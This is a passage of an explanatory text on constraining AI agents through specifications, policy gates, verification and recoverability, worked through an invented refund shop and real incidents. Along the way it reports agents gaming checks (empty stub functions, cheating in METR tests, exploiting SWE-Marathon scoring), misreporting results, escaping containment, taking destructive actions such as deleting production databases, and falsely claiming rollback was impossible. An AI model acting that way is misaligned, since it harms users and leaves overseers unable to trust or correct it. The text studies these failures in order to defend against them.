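The invented shop's full specification follows. Ordinary software can check the clauses marked CODE. Checking those marked MODEL needs a language model, and checking those marked JUDGMENT needs a person.

```
OPERATION  settle one refund request            version 1.0
OWNER      head of customer service

INPUTS
I1  The message is in English                          MODEL
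I2  The order cost at most $500 and is at most
    90 days old                                        CODE
I3  The message asks for a refund on one order         MODEL

PRECONDITIONS
P1  The customer has signed in to the account that
    placed the order and entered a one-time code
    from its email address                             CODE
P2  That address has not changed in the past 7 days    CODE
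P3  Order, payment and earlier-refund records all
    loaded within the past 15 minutes                  CODE

TOOLS (the harness refuses all others)
T1  read policy; read order, payments, courier record
    and photos, for this order only                    CODE
T2  issue refund: to the card that paid, once per item CODE
T3  send email: to the address on the account          CODE
T4  hand to clerk: always available                    CODE

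INVARIANTS
V1  Refunds on an order never exceed what the
    customer paid for it                               CODE
V2  No message, photo or note can alter these rules    CODE

LIMITS
L1  $500 in refunds per order                          CODE
L2  3 refunds and $600 per customer in 30 days         CODE
L3  $15,000 in refunds by the agent in any hour,
    $200,000 in any day                                CODE
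L4  40 tool calls and 10 minutes per request           CODE

RESULT
R1  The case ends as paid and confirmed, refused with
    reasons, or with a clerk                           CODE
R2  The amount matches the policy table for this item
    and this reason                                    CODE
R3  The reason fits the customer's story and photos    MODEL
R4  The email is clear and correct                     MODEL
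R5  The outcome is fair to an honest customer          JUDGMENT

STOP
S1  When R1 holds                                      CODE
S2  At any limit, or after the harness has refused
    the same call twice                                CODE

ASK OR HAND OVER
E1  Ask the customer if the item or fault is unclear   MODEL
E2  Hand to a clerk if an input, precondition or limit
    fails; at L3, also page the duty manager           CODE
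E3  Hand to a clerk if the evidence conflicts or the
    customer mentions an injury or a lawyer            MODEL
E4  Hand to a clerk if the case is odd enough that the
    rules may give a bad answer                        JUDGMENT
```

Some of these clauses overlap on purpose. I2 and V1 together already keep refunds below $500 per order, but both rely on the order record. If the record wrongly lists a $40 kettle at $4,000, L1 still holds.

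The totals in L3 are based on the shop's volume. At 137 requests an hour and an assumed $50 per refund, the agent would spend about $6,850 an hour if it paid every claim, so an hourly total of $15,000 leaves room for busy periods. With the hourly total alone, a steady fault could add $8,150 an hour, or almost $200,000 a day, without exceeding the limit. The daily total reduces that to about $36,000 a day.

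Code can check 19 of the 27 clauses, a model has to check six, and two need a person. The specification is weaker than that ratio makes it look, because a customer who sends a photo of a neighbour's broken kettle can pass all 19 code checks. Those checks limit the size of a wrong payout, but R3 largely determines how many wrong payouts there are, so the shop's target of ten a month depends mostly on how well a model reads photos and stories.

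Song proposes having code check every safety rule and having a model grade only quality, after the team has compared the model's grades with experts'. A run passes only if both kinds of check pass, and an inconclusive safety check fails the run. The refund agent can't follow this division completely because a model has to judge whether the claim is genuine, which is the question most expensive to get wrong.

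Including R5 and E4 in the specification helps someone remember them but doesn't enforce them. Shajari (2026) warns in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* that encoding a requirement in a policy doesn't guarantee protection if nobody can reliably observe or enforce it. The shop can have clerks score R5 on a random sample of closed cases. E4 is harder because it requires the agent to notice what the people who wrote the rules missed.

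The same operation also needs different clauses at different autonomy levels. While clerks still approve payments, T2 would include their sign-off. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that run networks and cloud services, ties each level to its own reading tools, writing tools and checks that the agent cannot bypass. The survey found fairly strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, but much less for agents with authority to change live systems, which T2 grants.

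### AgentSpec: trigger, check, enforce

Pseudocode has to become rules that a program can run. AgentSpec is a small language for this purpose, which Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, built on LangChain, a popular framework for writing agents. Each rule names an event that triggers it, the conditions to check and the action to enforce. The refund shop could write L1 like this:

```
rule @hold_large_refund
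trigger
    issue_refund
check
    order_refunds_exceed(500)
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

When the model proposes a refund, AgentSpec evaluates the condition, a short Python function that returns true or false, before the tool runs. If it returns true, a person has to approve the payment. The other built-in responses are to stop the agent, run a predefined action instead, or make the model re-examine its plan. Rules can fire before an action, when the state of the environment changes, or when the agent finishes.

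A rule takes effect only if all its conditions are true, so the shop needs separate rules for refund size and identity verification. If it instead added "identity not verified" as a second line under `check`, the rule would catch only oversized refunds to unverified customers and would let through a $600 refund to a verified one.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on three kinds of agent. For agents that write and run code, they used 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, such as copying sensitive files, and wrote one rule per category. They report that the rules stopped over 90% of unsafe executions. Adding up the paper's category counts gives a lower figure: the rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs that the agent tried to run, or 79%. The share rises to 91% without two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the requested bug. In one category, side-channel vulnerabilities,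 the rules flagged only 3 of 25 programs. The researchers judged 58 of the 333 flagged programs, about one in six, to be harmless and let them run.

The second agent did household tasks with a robot arm. Without rules, it carried out 79% of the dangerous instructions in the worst of ten categories, and with rules it carried out none in any category. Its completion of safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%, a loss of about one in 13 of the safe tasks it used to finish. At a shop that automates refunds, a similar loss would leave honest customers waiting for a clerk. For self-driving software, the rules prevented violations in all eight test scenarios. Checking a condition took under three milliseconds on average, while the code and household agents took about 10 to 25 seconds to run.

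The researchers also asked OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time, to write the rules. Its rules caught 87% of the risky code. For the household agent, they report 96% precision and 71% recall, so nearly all the actions the rules stopped were dangerous, but 29% of dangerous actions got through. (Elsewhere the paper gives the 96% as the share of risky cases stopped, which doesn't fit with that recall.) One rule protected only the configuration files named in its examples. Another, meant to prevent spills, banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. The model also missed that a kettle full of wine shouldn't go on a stove. Today's models would probably write better rules, but an owner who accepts generated rules still has to check for ones that are too narrow or too broad.

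### Cedar and behavioural contracts

AgentSpec starts from permission: an action that matches no rule goes ahead. Authorization languages, which companies have long used to decide who may open which file, usually start from refusal. Cedar, which Amazon released as open source in 2023 and uses in its cloud services, denies every request unless some policy permits it, and a single matching `forbid` policy overrides any number of permits. A refund policy might read:

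```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"refunds",
  action == Action::"issueRefund",
  resource
) when {
  context.identityVerified &&
  resource.refundedCents + context.amountCents <= 50000 &&
  context.paidThisHourCents + context.amountCents <= 1500000
};
```

If the shop leaves a tool out of its rules, Cedar blocks it, while AgentSpec lets the agent use it. Blocking is the better default for an agent that spends money.

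Cedar also returns only allow or deny, so the surrounding software must hand denied requests to a clerk. It doesn't store earlier requests either, so the shop's own software has to count the hourly total used in the policy and supply it to Cedar. If that software supplies zero, the limit has no effect. But Cedar's policies have no loops and can't run arbitrary code, so a tool can analyse every possible request and show, for example, that no policy allows more than $500 per order. AgentSpec's conditions are free-form Python and can depend on everything the agent has done, which makes them much harder to analyse.

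Neither language has a natural way to express clauses such as "be polite", which matter over a whole conversation and which an agent can breach slightly and then repair. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, covers these with soft limits, which an agent may breach as long as it recovers within a set number of steps. Hard limits must always hold. A contract consists of preconditions, invariants, rules on actions, and recovery steps. Bhardwaj also proves that if an agent drifts from its instructions at rate α and the recovery steps pull it back at a faster rate γ, its average drift settles at α/γ. The proof models drift as random movement with a steady pull back towards the centre, which does not describe a customer who finds a phrase that makes the agent drift and keeps using it.

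Across 1,980 sessions with seven models, the contracts detected 5.2 to 6.8 soft breaches per session that agents without contracts missed. This comparison is not very informative, because agents without contracts had no mechanism for detecting breaches. The rate of compliance with hard limits, 88% to 100%, is more informative, but 88% would be too low for the refund shop. Soft limits suit the tone of an email, but the shop should put its $500 limit in a gate that checks each payment before it goes through.

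### Fixed workflow or open-ended agent

Once the limits are written down, the shop must decide how much the model may choose within them. In an open-ended design, the model picks every next step. In a fixed workflow, the model only answers particular questions along the way. Most of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed used fixed workflows. In a fixed workflow for refunds, code would verify the customer, load the records and look up the policy. The model would then choose the reason for the claim and judge whether the photos support it. Finally, code would calculate the amount and pay it.

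By the same crude arithmetic, if the model made two decisions per request instead of 12, each right 99.9% of the time, failed requests would fall from about 1,200 a month to about 200 without any improvement in the model. That is still 20 times the target. The estimate also assumes that the cases fit the workflow. A gift returned by its recipient, or an order that arrived in two parcels, may need a lookup that the workflow doesn't include.

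*RecSys Factory* (Ao, Fang and Xu, 2026) describes how agents help run the systems that recommend products in three business lines at Tencent, a Chinese technology company. The agents have autonomy "at decision points, not over pipelines". The steps for preparing data, training a model and testing it stay fixed, and the agent makes narrow choices within them, such as which data table to refresh, using 29 written guides that list known pitfalls. When a business metric moves, the agent diagnoses the cause and drafts a change, and a person decides whether to apply it.

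Over 78 days, the platform ran 1,624 tool commands, of which 78.6% succeeded, or about 84% counting those that correctly returned a "still waiting" status. A fixed sequence evidently doesn't make the individual steps reliable. The paper cites a 42% failure rate for a free-form research agent, but on different tasks, so it doesn't show how an open-ended agent would have done at Tencent. The authors recall that setting up a new business line took about three days instead of 14, but they didn't track a baseline.

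Song advises using an agent only when tests show that its benefits justify the extra cost and complexity over a workflow or plain code. If code could check every clause of the refund specification, ordinary software could probably settle the refunds too, and the shop wouldn't need a language model. The model is worth having for the clauses marked MODEL. A sensible compromise is to let the agent investigate in any order with read-only tools, but fix the sequence of steps once it proposes a payment.

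### How specifications fail

The most common weakness in a specification is missing cases, because the people who know the rules often haven't written them down. At Tencent, the agent's diagnoses made sense on the evidence it had but broke business rules it had no access to. People there also made decisions for undocumented reasons, such as an upcoming campaign or a regulatory freeze. Song suggests starting with 8 to 20 scenarios that cover normal, borderline, broken and hostile situations, and later grouping real cases that resemble none of them to find what the specification left out. Until a case is covered, the safest rule is for the agent to hand it over.

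A sequence of steps can do harm even if each one is permitted. In one of the tasks used to test AgentSpec, the household agent planned to find a mug, fill it with water, pick it up, find a laptop and pour the water on it. The first four steps are harmless, and so is pouring water on a houseplant, so the rule checks what the agent is about to pour onto. In the shop, a thief who has taken over an account might change its email address, receive the one-time code there and claim a refund, passing P1 at each step. P2 therefore checks the previous seven days. L2 similarly stops a customer who places 20 small orders and reports each one broken. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) describes a more general approach, "Policies on Paths", in which every rule takes the agent's whole history as its input. This can catch more harmful sequences, but only if somebody has thought of them beforehand.

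Rules also become outdated. If the shop shortens its refund window to 30 days and nobody edits I2, the agent will keep paying refunds under the old window. Approvals can become outdated too. In Shajari's example, a trading agent gets approval for an order and queues it, but new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit before the order goes out. A worker that treats the queued order as approved would still send it, so Shajari gives each approval a version number and has the last checkpoint reject old versions. A setting that looks current may also not be in force. At Tencent, one item's actual weight in the recommendations was 67 times lower than the value operators saw.

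*ToolContractGate* (Gupta, 2026) stores a fingerprint of each approved tool's description and compares it before a call to catch tools that have changed since approval. In 45 synthetic cases, its checks blocked 29 of the 35 faults and flagged the other six for review or with a warning. They blocked none of the ten safe cases, but a method that wrongly blocks 26% of safe cases would still have about a one in 20 chance of that result. The method also misses changes to what a tool's inputs mean if the description stays the same. For example, if a payment tool switches from cents to dollars but keeps its description, an agent's request for 4,000, meant as $40, passes every check and the customer receives $4,000.

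An agent can also satisfy the wording of a criterion without serving its purpose. R1 accepts any handover to a clerk, so the shop needs its separate limit on escalations. Song gives avoidable handovers their own error budget. R2 requires the amount to match the reason, so a model trying to please a customer could pick whichever reason pays most, and only R3 guards against this. Models do exploit such gaps, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it cheated in METR's tests. Where possible, the shop should therefore check results against records the agent can't write, such as the courier's own damage report. The interface can also misrepresent a result. In Song's example, a system returns "insufficient evidence" and the interface displays it as a green card marked "Confirmed".

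### Work that resists specification

Refunds are arguably an easy case, and much valuable work has no policy table. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested models on its own staff's tasks, including planning research and designing graphics. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

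Earlier results support the critic more directly. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that involve judgment or picking up a pattern from examples. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. Given many samples of Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 still produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a simple one. Open-ended tasks may just be harder, so this doesn't prove that the lack of a specification caused the failures. But the models did worst on tasks that a company would also struggle to specify.

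Epoch's staff could nevertheless describe good work well enough to grade it against a list of criteria. They lacked a check that software could run, though such checks are easy to write for some failures. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to answer that 22% of runs returned nothing, and it reported those failures as a key finding about the models. A clause that halted the experiment once 1% of runs came back empty would have caught the mistake early, but, in line with the critic's point, somebody would have had to think of it beforehand.

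A company can also limit the effects of work whose quality it can't specify. A research agent with read-only data, a $200 computing budget and no means of publishing can do little harm beyond wasting money and time, though a person still has to read its report. Epoch now partly automates basic chart-making, and dropped it from its tests because Fable 5.1 makes an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. That success rate is far below three nines, so it is good enough only if someone checks the charts.

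## Checking each operation before and after it runs

The refund specification has no effect until software applies it to a particular tool call. Suppose a customer named Ana has reported the cracked kettle, and the model has looked at the photos and proposes this call:

```
issue_refund(
  order:        "A-10482",
  item:         1,
  amount_cents: 4000,
  reason:       "damaged_on_arrival"
)
```

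No money has moved yet. In the invented shop, the harness checks the call in four ways before it pays and once more afterwards.

### One refund, from proposal to confirmation

The harness first checks the call's format. The amount must be a whole number of cents, the reason must be on the shop's list, and the order number must match the open case. These checks catch an amount of "forty dollars" but not a plausible wrong value such as 400 cents. The call has no field for a card number because the harness looks up the card itself, which is safer than letting the model supply a number and then checking it.

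The call then reaches the policy gate, software outside the model that allows, blocks or holds each tool call. The agent cannot change the gate. The gate applies the clauses marked CODE, checking, for example, that the customer entered the one-time code and that the payment stays within the limits. It must take its facts from the shop's databases. If the model could fill in the field `identityVerified`, the gate would only be checking what the model wrote, not whether the customer was verified.

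The next check is on the current state of the order. The specification lets the agent use records up to 15 minutes old, and in that time a clerk may have refunded the same kettle. Rereading the order just before paying helps, but a clerk's refund could still go through in between. The shop can prevent this by reserving the refund before paying it. In a single database operation, the harness records a pending refund of $40 only if all paid and pending refunds, including this one, total no more than the price of the order. If clerks' refunds go through the same operation, the second attempt to refund the kettle gets an error.

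The harness then simulates the effect of the call. The refunded amount on one order should go from $0 to $40, one card should receive $40, and nothing else should change. A refund tool may have other effects, such as cancelling the other items in the order. A trial in the payment provider's test environment would also catch the change of units described earlier, where the tool starts treating 4,000 as dollars. A simulation written by the shop would probably miss it, because it would still assume the tool reads amounts in cents.

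The harness makes the payment only at this point, and attaches a unique reference to it. It then looks up that reference in the payment system and compares the order, card and amount with the request. It can't rely on the provider's immediate reply, since "accepted" may only mean that the payment is in a queue. If no reply comes, the harness looks up the reference before trying again, because the first attempt may have worked. It marks the case as paid and sends the confirmation email only when the record matches the request.

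Most of the agent's 12 calls only read data, so they need only the format check and the gate. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026), a review of research on coding agents, recommends matching checks to risk in this way. A risky software change might need several independent tests and a trial release, far more than a correction to the documentation needs.

### Why the gate sits outside the model

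Code that compares a refund with a $500 limit gives the same answer whatever the customer writes. The shop could instead put "never refund more than $500" in the model's instructions, and the model would usually obey. But the model reads those instructions as text alongside the customer's message, so a customer who writes that a manager has approved an exception might persuade it to refund more.

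Pan, Hong and Xie recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, but restricting its authority like that of an untrusted service account (a login that software uses). They want companies to enforce the agent's operating rules through permissions and independent gates that the agent cannot waive.

Running the gate as separate software is not enough if the agent can bypass it. An agent that can run its own programs and find the payment system's password can pay without going through the gate. Only the gate should hold that password, and the agent should not have permission to edit the rules, the records the gate reads or the logs. Pan, Hong and Xie cite security evaluations in which agents escaped their intended containment or used available network access to affect real systems. The testers had reduced or disabled ordinary safeguards, so these cases are weak evidence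 of how often agents would do this in normal use.

In one large programming project, instructions were enough to prevent some disruptive operations but not others. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how dozens of copies of Claude rewrote Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript. Early on, the copies disrupted one another's work with commands that set aside or discarded changes. Sumner had the instructions changed to forbid those commands, and the work resumed. But some of Bun's tests start about 10,000 processes or write gigabytes to disk, and Sumner writes that these "needed stronger isolation than 'please'". He had the operating system limit their memory and processor use. Those limits did not cover disk space, so the machine still ran out of it and crashed several times.

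### What a proof, a runtime check and an outcome test guarantee

The gate is a program, so it can have bugs. The shop can gather evidence about the gate's code, each payment as it happens, and where the money ended up.

| Type of assurance | Refund example | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof about code | Whenever the gate allows a payment, recorded refunds on that order stay within $500 | Every possible request | Whether the rule is sensible and the gate's data are correct |
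| Runtime check | This $40 payment keeps the order within $500 | One action, at the moment it runs | Whether the data are correct and the customer deserves the refund |
| Outcome test | Ana's kettle was cracked, and she received $40 | The cases that somebody tests | All other cases |

A proof holds until someone changes the code or the rule. A runtime check can stop a bad payment, but an outcome test usually runs after the money has moved, so it can only reveal the mistake and help prevent the next one.

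A refund can satisfy every rule and still go to the wrong customer. Suppose the shop has just moved to a new payment provider, and an error in the transfer attached a payment from another customer, Ben, to Ana's order. Ana has signed in, the order is three days old, and nobody has refunded it before. The gate confirms that the refund will go to the card on the payment record. The simulation shows one order and one payment of $40, and the provider's record afterwards matches the request, but the $40 has gone to Ben.

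Each check that looked at the card used the same wrong record, so this is a common-cause failure, and checking that record again would not help. If the transfer shifted every row of the table by one, every refund would go to a stranger while the daily totals looked normal. An outcome test needs information from another source, such as the last four card digits on Ana's original receipt, or her answer when the shop asks whether the money has arrived.

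Programmers call a mistake like this a logic bug. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as software behavior that conflicts with the implicit rules for how the software should work. Logic bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. In Ana's case, nothing crashed or exceeded a limit. Anthropic tried four ways of using language models to find logic bugs and found that the simplest worked best.

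### Proofs about code in 2026

Formal verification means describing mathematically what a program must do and proving that it does so for every input the description covers. It used to take too much work for most software. The proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic and a company called Theorem did the work in a few weeks.

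The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. Anthropic turned the expected result of each test into a mathematical statement about the compiled program. Claude then wrote a proof of that statement, and the kernel of Rocq, a proof checker, accepted or rejected it. Nobody had to trust Claude's reasoning or read its proofs, which were too long for people to review. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report, puts their total length at about 180 million lines. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 per instruction.

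EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out the limits of the guarantee. It covers the 239 entry points where the fuzz tests call the libraries. For any input under 64 megabytes, the program finishes normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs assume a single-threaded program on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and a simplified model of Linux. Most servers use other processors, so the proofs don't directly cover the compiled versions they run.

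They also don't show that the libraries are free of other bugs. A library that returns a wrong answer without crashing can satisfy this guarantee, so a payment library could pass and still send Ana's money to Ben. Still, OpenNET reports that in this work Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one that let data overflow its allotted memory in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Some targets remained unproved.

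A second project came closer to proving that a program does its job. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) verified libsignal, the standard implementation of the encryption used by the messaging app Signal. They proved, among other things, that the code authenticates the parties and that a later theft of keys does not expose earlier messages. A person guides one agent as it writes the specification, and other agents then search for proofs on their own. Lean, another proof checker, accepts a proof only if it establishes the approved specification. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that people have to trust.

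Both projects verified code, whereas a refund agent needs checks on its actions, but the way they divide the work suits agents too. The model that generates the proofs can be unreliable because a small, dependable program checks everything it produces. As long as the checker and the specification are right, a bad proof only wastes computing time. A policy gate can check payments in the same way, and it is tiny compared with Signal's code, so proving properties of it should be feasible. Amazon has partly done this for Cedar, the rule language described earlier. It wrote a model of Cedar's decision procedure in Lean and proved, for instance, that a matching `forbid` policy always takes precedence. It then tests the working code against that model with many random requests.

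Now that proofs take much less work, the hard part is deciding what to prove. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification. They write for Runtime Verification, a company that sells this kind of work, but their example supports the argument. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise Anthropic's toolkit for building agents. A couple of short prompts produced 16 sets of fixes for bugs and timing errors. Those fixes are valuable, but they don't show that the rest of the toolkit is correct.

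A proof can also be sound while the software that the verified program depends on fails. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how fuzzing a verified implementation of zlib, a common compression format, uncovered a memory error in the Lean runtime, which the program ran on. For the shop's gate, the corresponding weak point is the database query that supplies the refund totals, because the proof doesn't cover it.

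### What the gate's own errors cost

A verified gate applies its rules exactly, but those rules can still allow a payment that the shop should have refused (a false accept) or stop one that the customer deserved (a false block). AgentSpec's rules produced both errors in the tests described earlier.

Suppose 2,000 of the invented shop's 100,000 monthly requests are undeserved. The gate stops 1,200 of them, plus 2,940 (3%) of the 98,000 legitimate requests. Clerks then review 4,140 cases, which costs $8,280 and prevents $60,000 in wrong payouts. The rules run in milliseconds, so the burden is almost entirely the clerks' time and the wait for honest customers.

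The other 800 undeserved requests satisfy every rule that code can check. To keep wrong payouts to ten a month, the model would have to refuse or hand over about 98.8% of them based on the photos and the customer's story. Stricter rules would reduce the 800 but send more honest customers to a clerk, so the shop should count both wrong payouts and honest customers who are not paid automatically.

### Tests good enough for an eleven-day run

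Good outcome tests can make it reasonable to let agents work for a long time without anyone approving each step. The clearest example so far is Bun, a project with 535,496 lines of Zig code that Sumner wanted to move to Rust, whose compiler rejects many memory errors. In May 2026 he ran up to 64 copies of a pre-release Claude Fable 5 at once. In 11 days they saved 6,778 sets of changes, or one every two to three minutes. The model use cost about $165,000 at list prices, and Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year.

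Sumner supervised the run, spending most of those days reading the output. When he saw a recurring mistake, he changed the instructions that produced it instead of correcting the code by hand. The changes came too fast for him to approve one by one, so other copies of Claude reviewed each change, an approach covered in the section on retries, votes and second models.

Bun's existing test suite made the result credible. It is written in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on the old version and the new one. On one version of Linux, its 60,624 tests made about 1.39 million checks. In the first full run, 972 test files failed, and two days later the number was down to 23. Sumner merged the new code once every test passed on all six platforms. He also confirmed by hand that the tests had run, and reports that nobody skipped or deleted any.

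A weaker check gave worse results in the same project. When the task was only to get the code to compile, Claude replaced functions that had errors with empty ones, which compile but fail a test of what the function is supposed to do. Bhati reports similar behaviour on SWE-Marathon, a set of very long programming tasks, where agents exploited the scoring instead of doing the work in 13.8% of attempts.

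Tests can also reject good work. Bhati cites an OpenAI audit of 138 programming tasks that a leading model did not solve consistently, which found serious faults in the tests or the task description in 59% of them. An agent working alone for days against a faulty test might break correct code to satisfy it.

Even Bun's tests missed 19 known regressions, which are things that used to work and then broke. One came from a line of code inside a debugging check. Rust removes such checks from the version it builds for users, so the line ran on developers' machines but was missing from the release. This broke a feature that refreshes web pages during development for some users. An outcome test covers only the conditions in which it runs, and these differed slightly from the users' conditions.

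The team has fixed all 19. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude, so outside confirmation is useful. Willison (2026) searched his own copy of Claude Code and found the names of 563 Rust files from the new Bun. This confirms that the port is in everyday use, but it doesn't rule out further regressions.

### When feedback arrives late

Insurance has no equivalent of Bun's test suite, and the interviews with agent developers showed that a bad decision there can stay hidden until it has done harm. The number of errors an agent makes before anyone notices is its decisions per day times its error rate times the feedback delay in days. For example, a hypothetical insurer's agent that makes 500 decisions a day and gets 1% of them wrong would make 300 wrong decisions if feedback took 60 days, and five if it took one day.

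Late feedback also misses one kind of error more than the other. Patients appeal wrongful refusals, but hardly anyone appeals a wrongful approval, so an agent that approved everything would draw few complaints. Likewise, at the refund shop, Ana will write again if her $40 never arrives, but a customer who received an undeserved refund will keep quiet.

The insurer can shorten the delay by having experts decide a random sample of cases on the same day, without seeing the agent's answers. This only measures agreement with the experts, who also make mistakes, but the results arrive in time to stop a recurring error. Until an insurer has a test like this, it has little basis for letting an agent run as freely as Sumner's did, even if the model is just as capable.

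### The agent's own report

The summary an agent usually writes when it finishes is available immediately and takes almost no extra work, but it is an unreliable test of the outcome because it can repeat the agent's errors. If a model misreads the damage in a photo, its summary will probably include the same mistake.

An agent's description of its work can also make poor work sound acceptable. During the Bun project, Claude began writing long comments to explain its workarounds. Sumner told the copies of Claude that reviewed the code to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours. A shop that tolerates at most one wrong payout in 10,000 requests needs a check that doesn't depend on how the agent describes its work.

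A report can also leave out a problem. Suppose Ana's photos fail to load, and the agent settles the claim based only on her story and reports "damage confirmed". The refund specification would not stop this, because clause P3 requires the order, payment and earlier-refund records to load but doesn't mention photos. The harness made the failed request, so its log contains it. The shop should add photos to P3 for damage claims and have the harness determine from its log which evidence the agent received.

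The harness should still check the agent's summary for reported problems. If the agent writes that a photo would not load, for example, the harness should send the case to a clerk. The harness should run its usual checks even when the summary mentions no problem.

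## Limiting and undoing the damage of a wrong action

Some wrong actions will pass every check, like the refund that went to Ben's card instead of Ana's. Pan, Hong and Xie want failures to be detectable, limited in severity and recoverable. A company can often achieve this with ordinary software, without improving the model.

### What can be undone

An action is reversible if the company can restore the earlier state exactly. It is compensable if a second action can repair most of the harm. If neither is possible, it is irreversible.

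| Class | In the invented refund shop | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Changing an order's status | Editing a file under version control |
| Compensable | Booking a courier to collect a broken kettle, then cancelling for a fee | Reserving a hotel room that the agent can cancel at a cost |
| Irreversible | Emailing one customer's records to another | Deleting the only copy of a database |

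How reversible an action is depends on the setup as well as the action. A refund waiting in the shop's payment queue is reversible. Once the bank has paid Ben, the shop can still send Ana the $40 it owes her, but it needs Ben's cooperation to recover the first $40. In Anthropic's sample, 0.8% of the agent calls looked irreversible, so a company may need to change only a few tools to make most of an agent's work recoverable.

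*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes letting an agent act first and having a person check the result afterwards, rather than approve the action beforehand. The paper argues that people can judge the result of an action more easily than the action itself, especially when it is a piece of code. Actions that can be reversed would have an undo, and the others would be subject to "damage confinement", a limit on the harm they could do. For example, an agent might have permission to read email but not to send it.

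GoEX pairs each action with an undo action, which either a developer or the language model writes. The undo has to be specific. To take back a Slack message, for example, it must delete exactly the messages the agent sent. For databases, GoEX offers two methods. The first makes the change at once and runs an opposite command if the user objects. GoEX tests that command on a small mock database before relying on it, but the model also generates the mock database, so the model can overlook the same case in both the command and the test. The second method holds the change open until the user accepts it. This is slower, but the database itself guarantees the undo. The GoEX paper presents a design and doesn't measure how often the undos work.

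### Less access and more copies

Under least privilege, an agent gets only the permissions its task needs. The refund agent doesn't need to delete orders, so its login shouldn't allow it. Companies can apply the same principle throughout by using separate credentials for each job, so that a mistake with one login can't affect the systems behind another.

A staging copy serves the same purpose as the sandboxes described earlier. It needs its own credentials, because an agent that can also log in to the live system may change it by mistake.

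Snapshots save the state of a system at one moment so that someone can restore it later. Restoring one also discards the good work done since. If the refund shop takes a snapshot at midnight and restores it at 3 p.m., it loses the records of about 2,000 requests. The payments have still gone out, but the agent could find no record of them and refund the same orders again. Point-in-time recovery, which the hosting company Railway describes in its documentation, reduces the loss by logging every change, so an engineer can restore the state just before the fault. The shop should still compare the restored records with the payment provider's before the agent resumes.

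### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur who was testing it. Fortune (2025) reported that the data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. A "code and action freeze" was in force and the agent had instructions not to proceed without human approval, but evidently neither had removed its ability to change the live data.

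Separate databases and credentials for development and production would have prevented the deletion, as would a read-only login during the freeze. Within days, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and production in a post that LatestLY quotes.

Lemkin recovered the data with a rollback, although the agent had told him that rollback was impossible and that every version of the database was gone. According to The Stack, Replit's rollback reverts the whole development environment, including any edits people have made since the chosen point. A company should rehearse recovery before it needs it, and shouldn't rely on an agent's claims about what is recoverable.

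The second loss, at PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms, was worse for the customers. Its founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. A Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's host, using an access token from an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains. The volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds. Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, dates the incident to 24 April and adds that the volume had the same name in staging and production.

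Railway kept the volume's backups on the volume itself, so they appeared to be lost too. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. The next day, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of who they were, and Crane helped rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data, according to the company's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway also keeps off-site copies for disasters.

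Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the process for creating tokens didn't make that option obvious. A token that worked only in staging would have prevented the loss. However, most of the scopes Abdelwahab lists limit where a token works but not what it can do, so a token for managing production domains might still have been able to delete production data.

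A delay would have been a more dependable protection. Railway already held deletions made through its website for 48 hours, but it immediately carried out those made through its programming interface. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS loss, another customer had deleted the wrong production volume through the same interface. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a staff member replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the interface only after the PocketOS loss. If it had done so after the earlier loss, Crane could have cancelled the PocketOS deletion that afternoon. A recent backup with another provider, under a different login, would have reduced three months of missing bookings to perhaps a day.

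### Delays, safe retries and sagas

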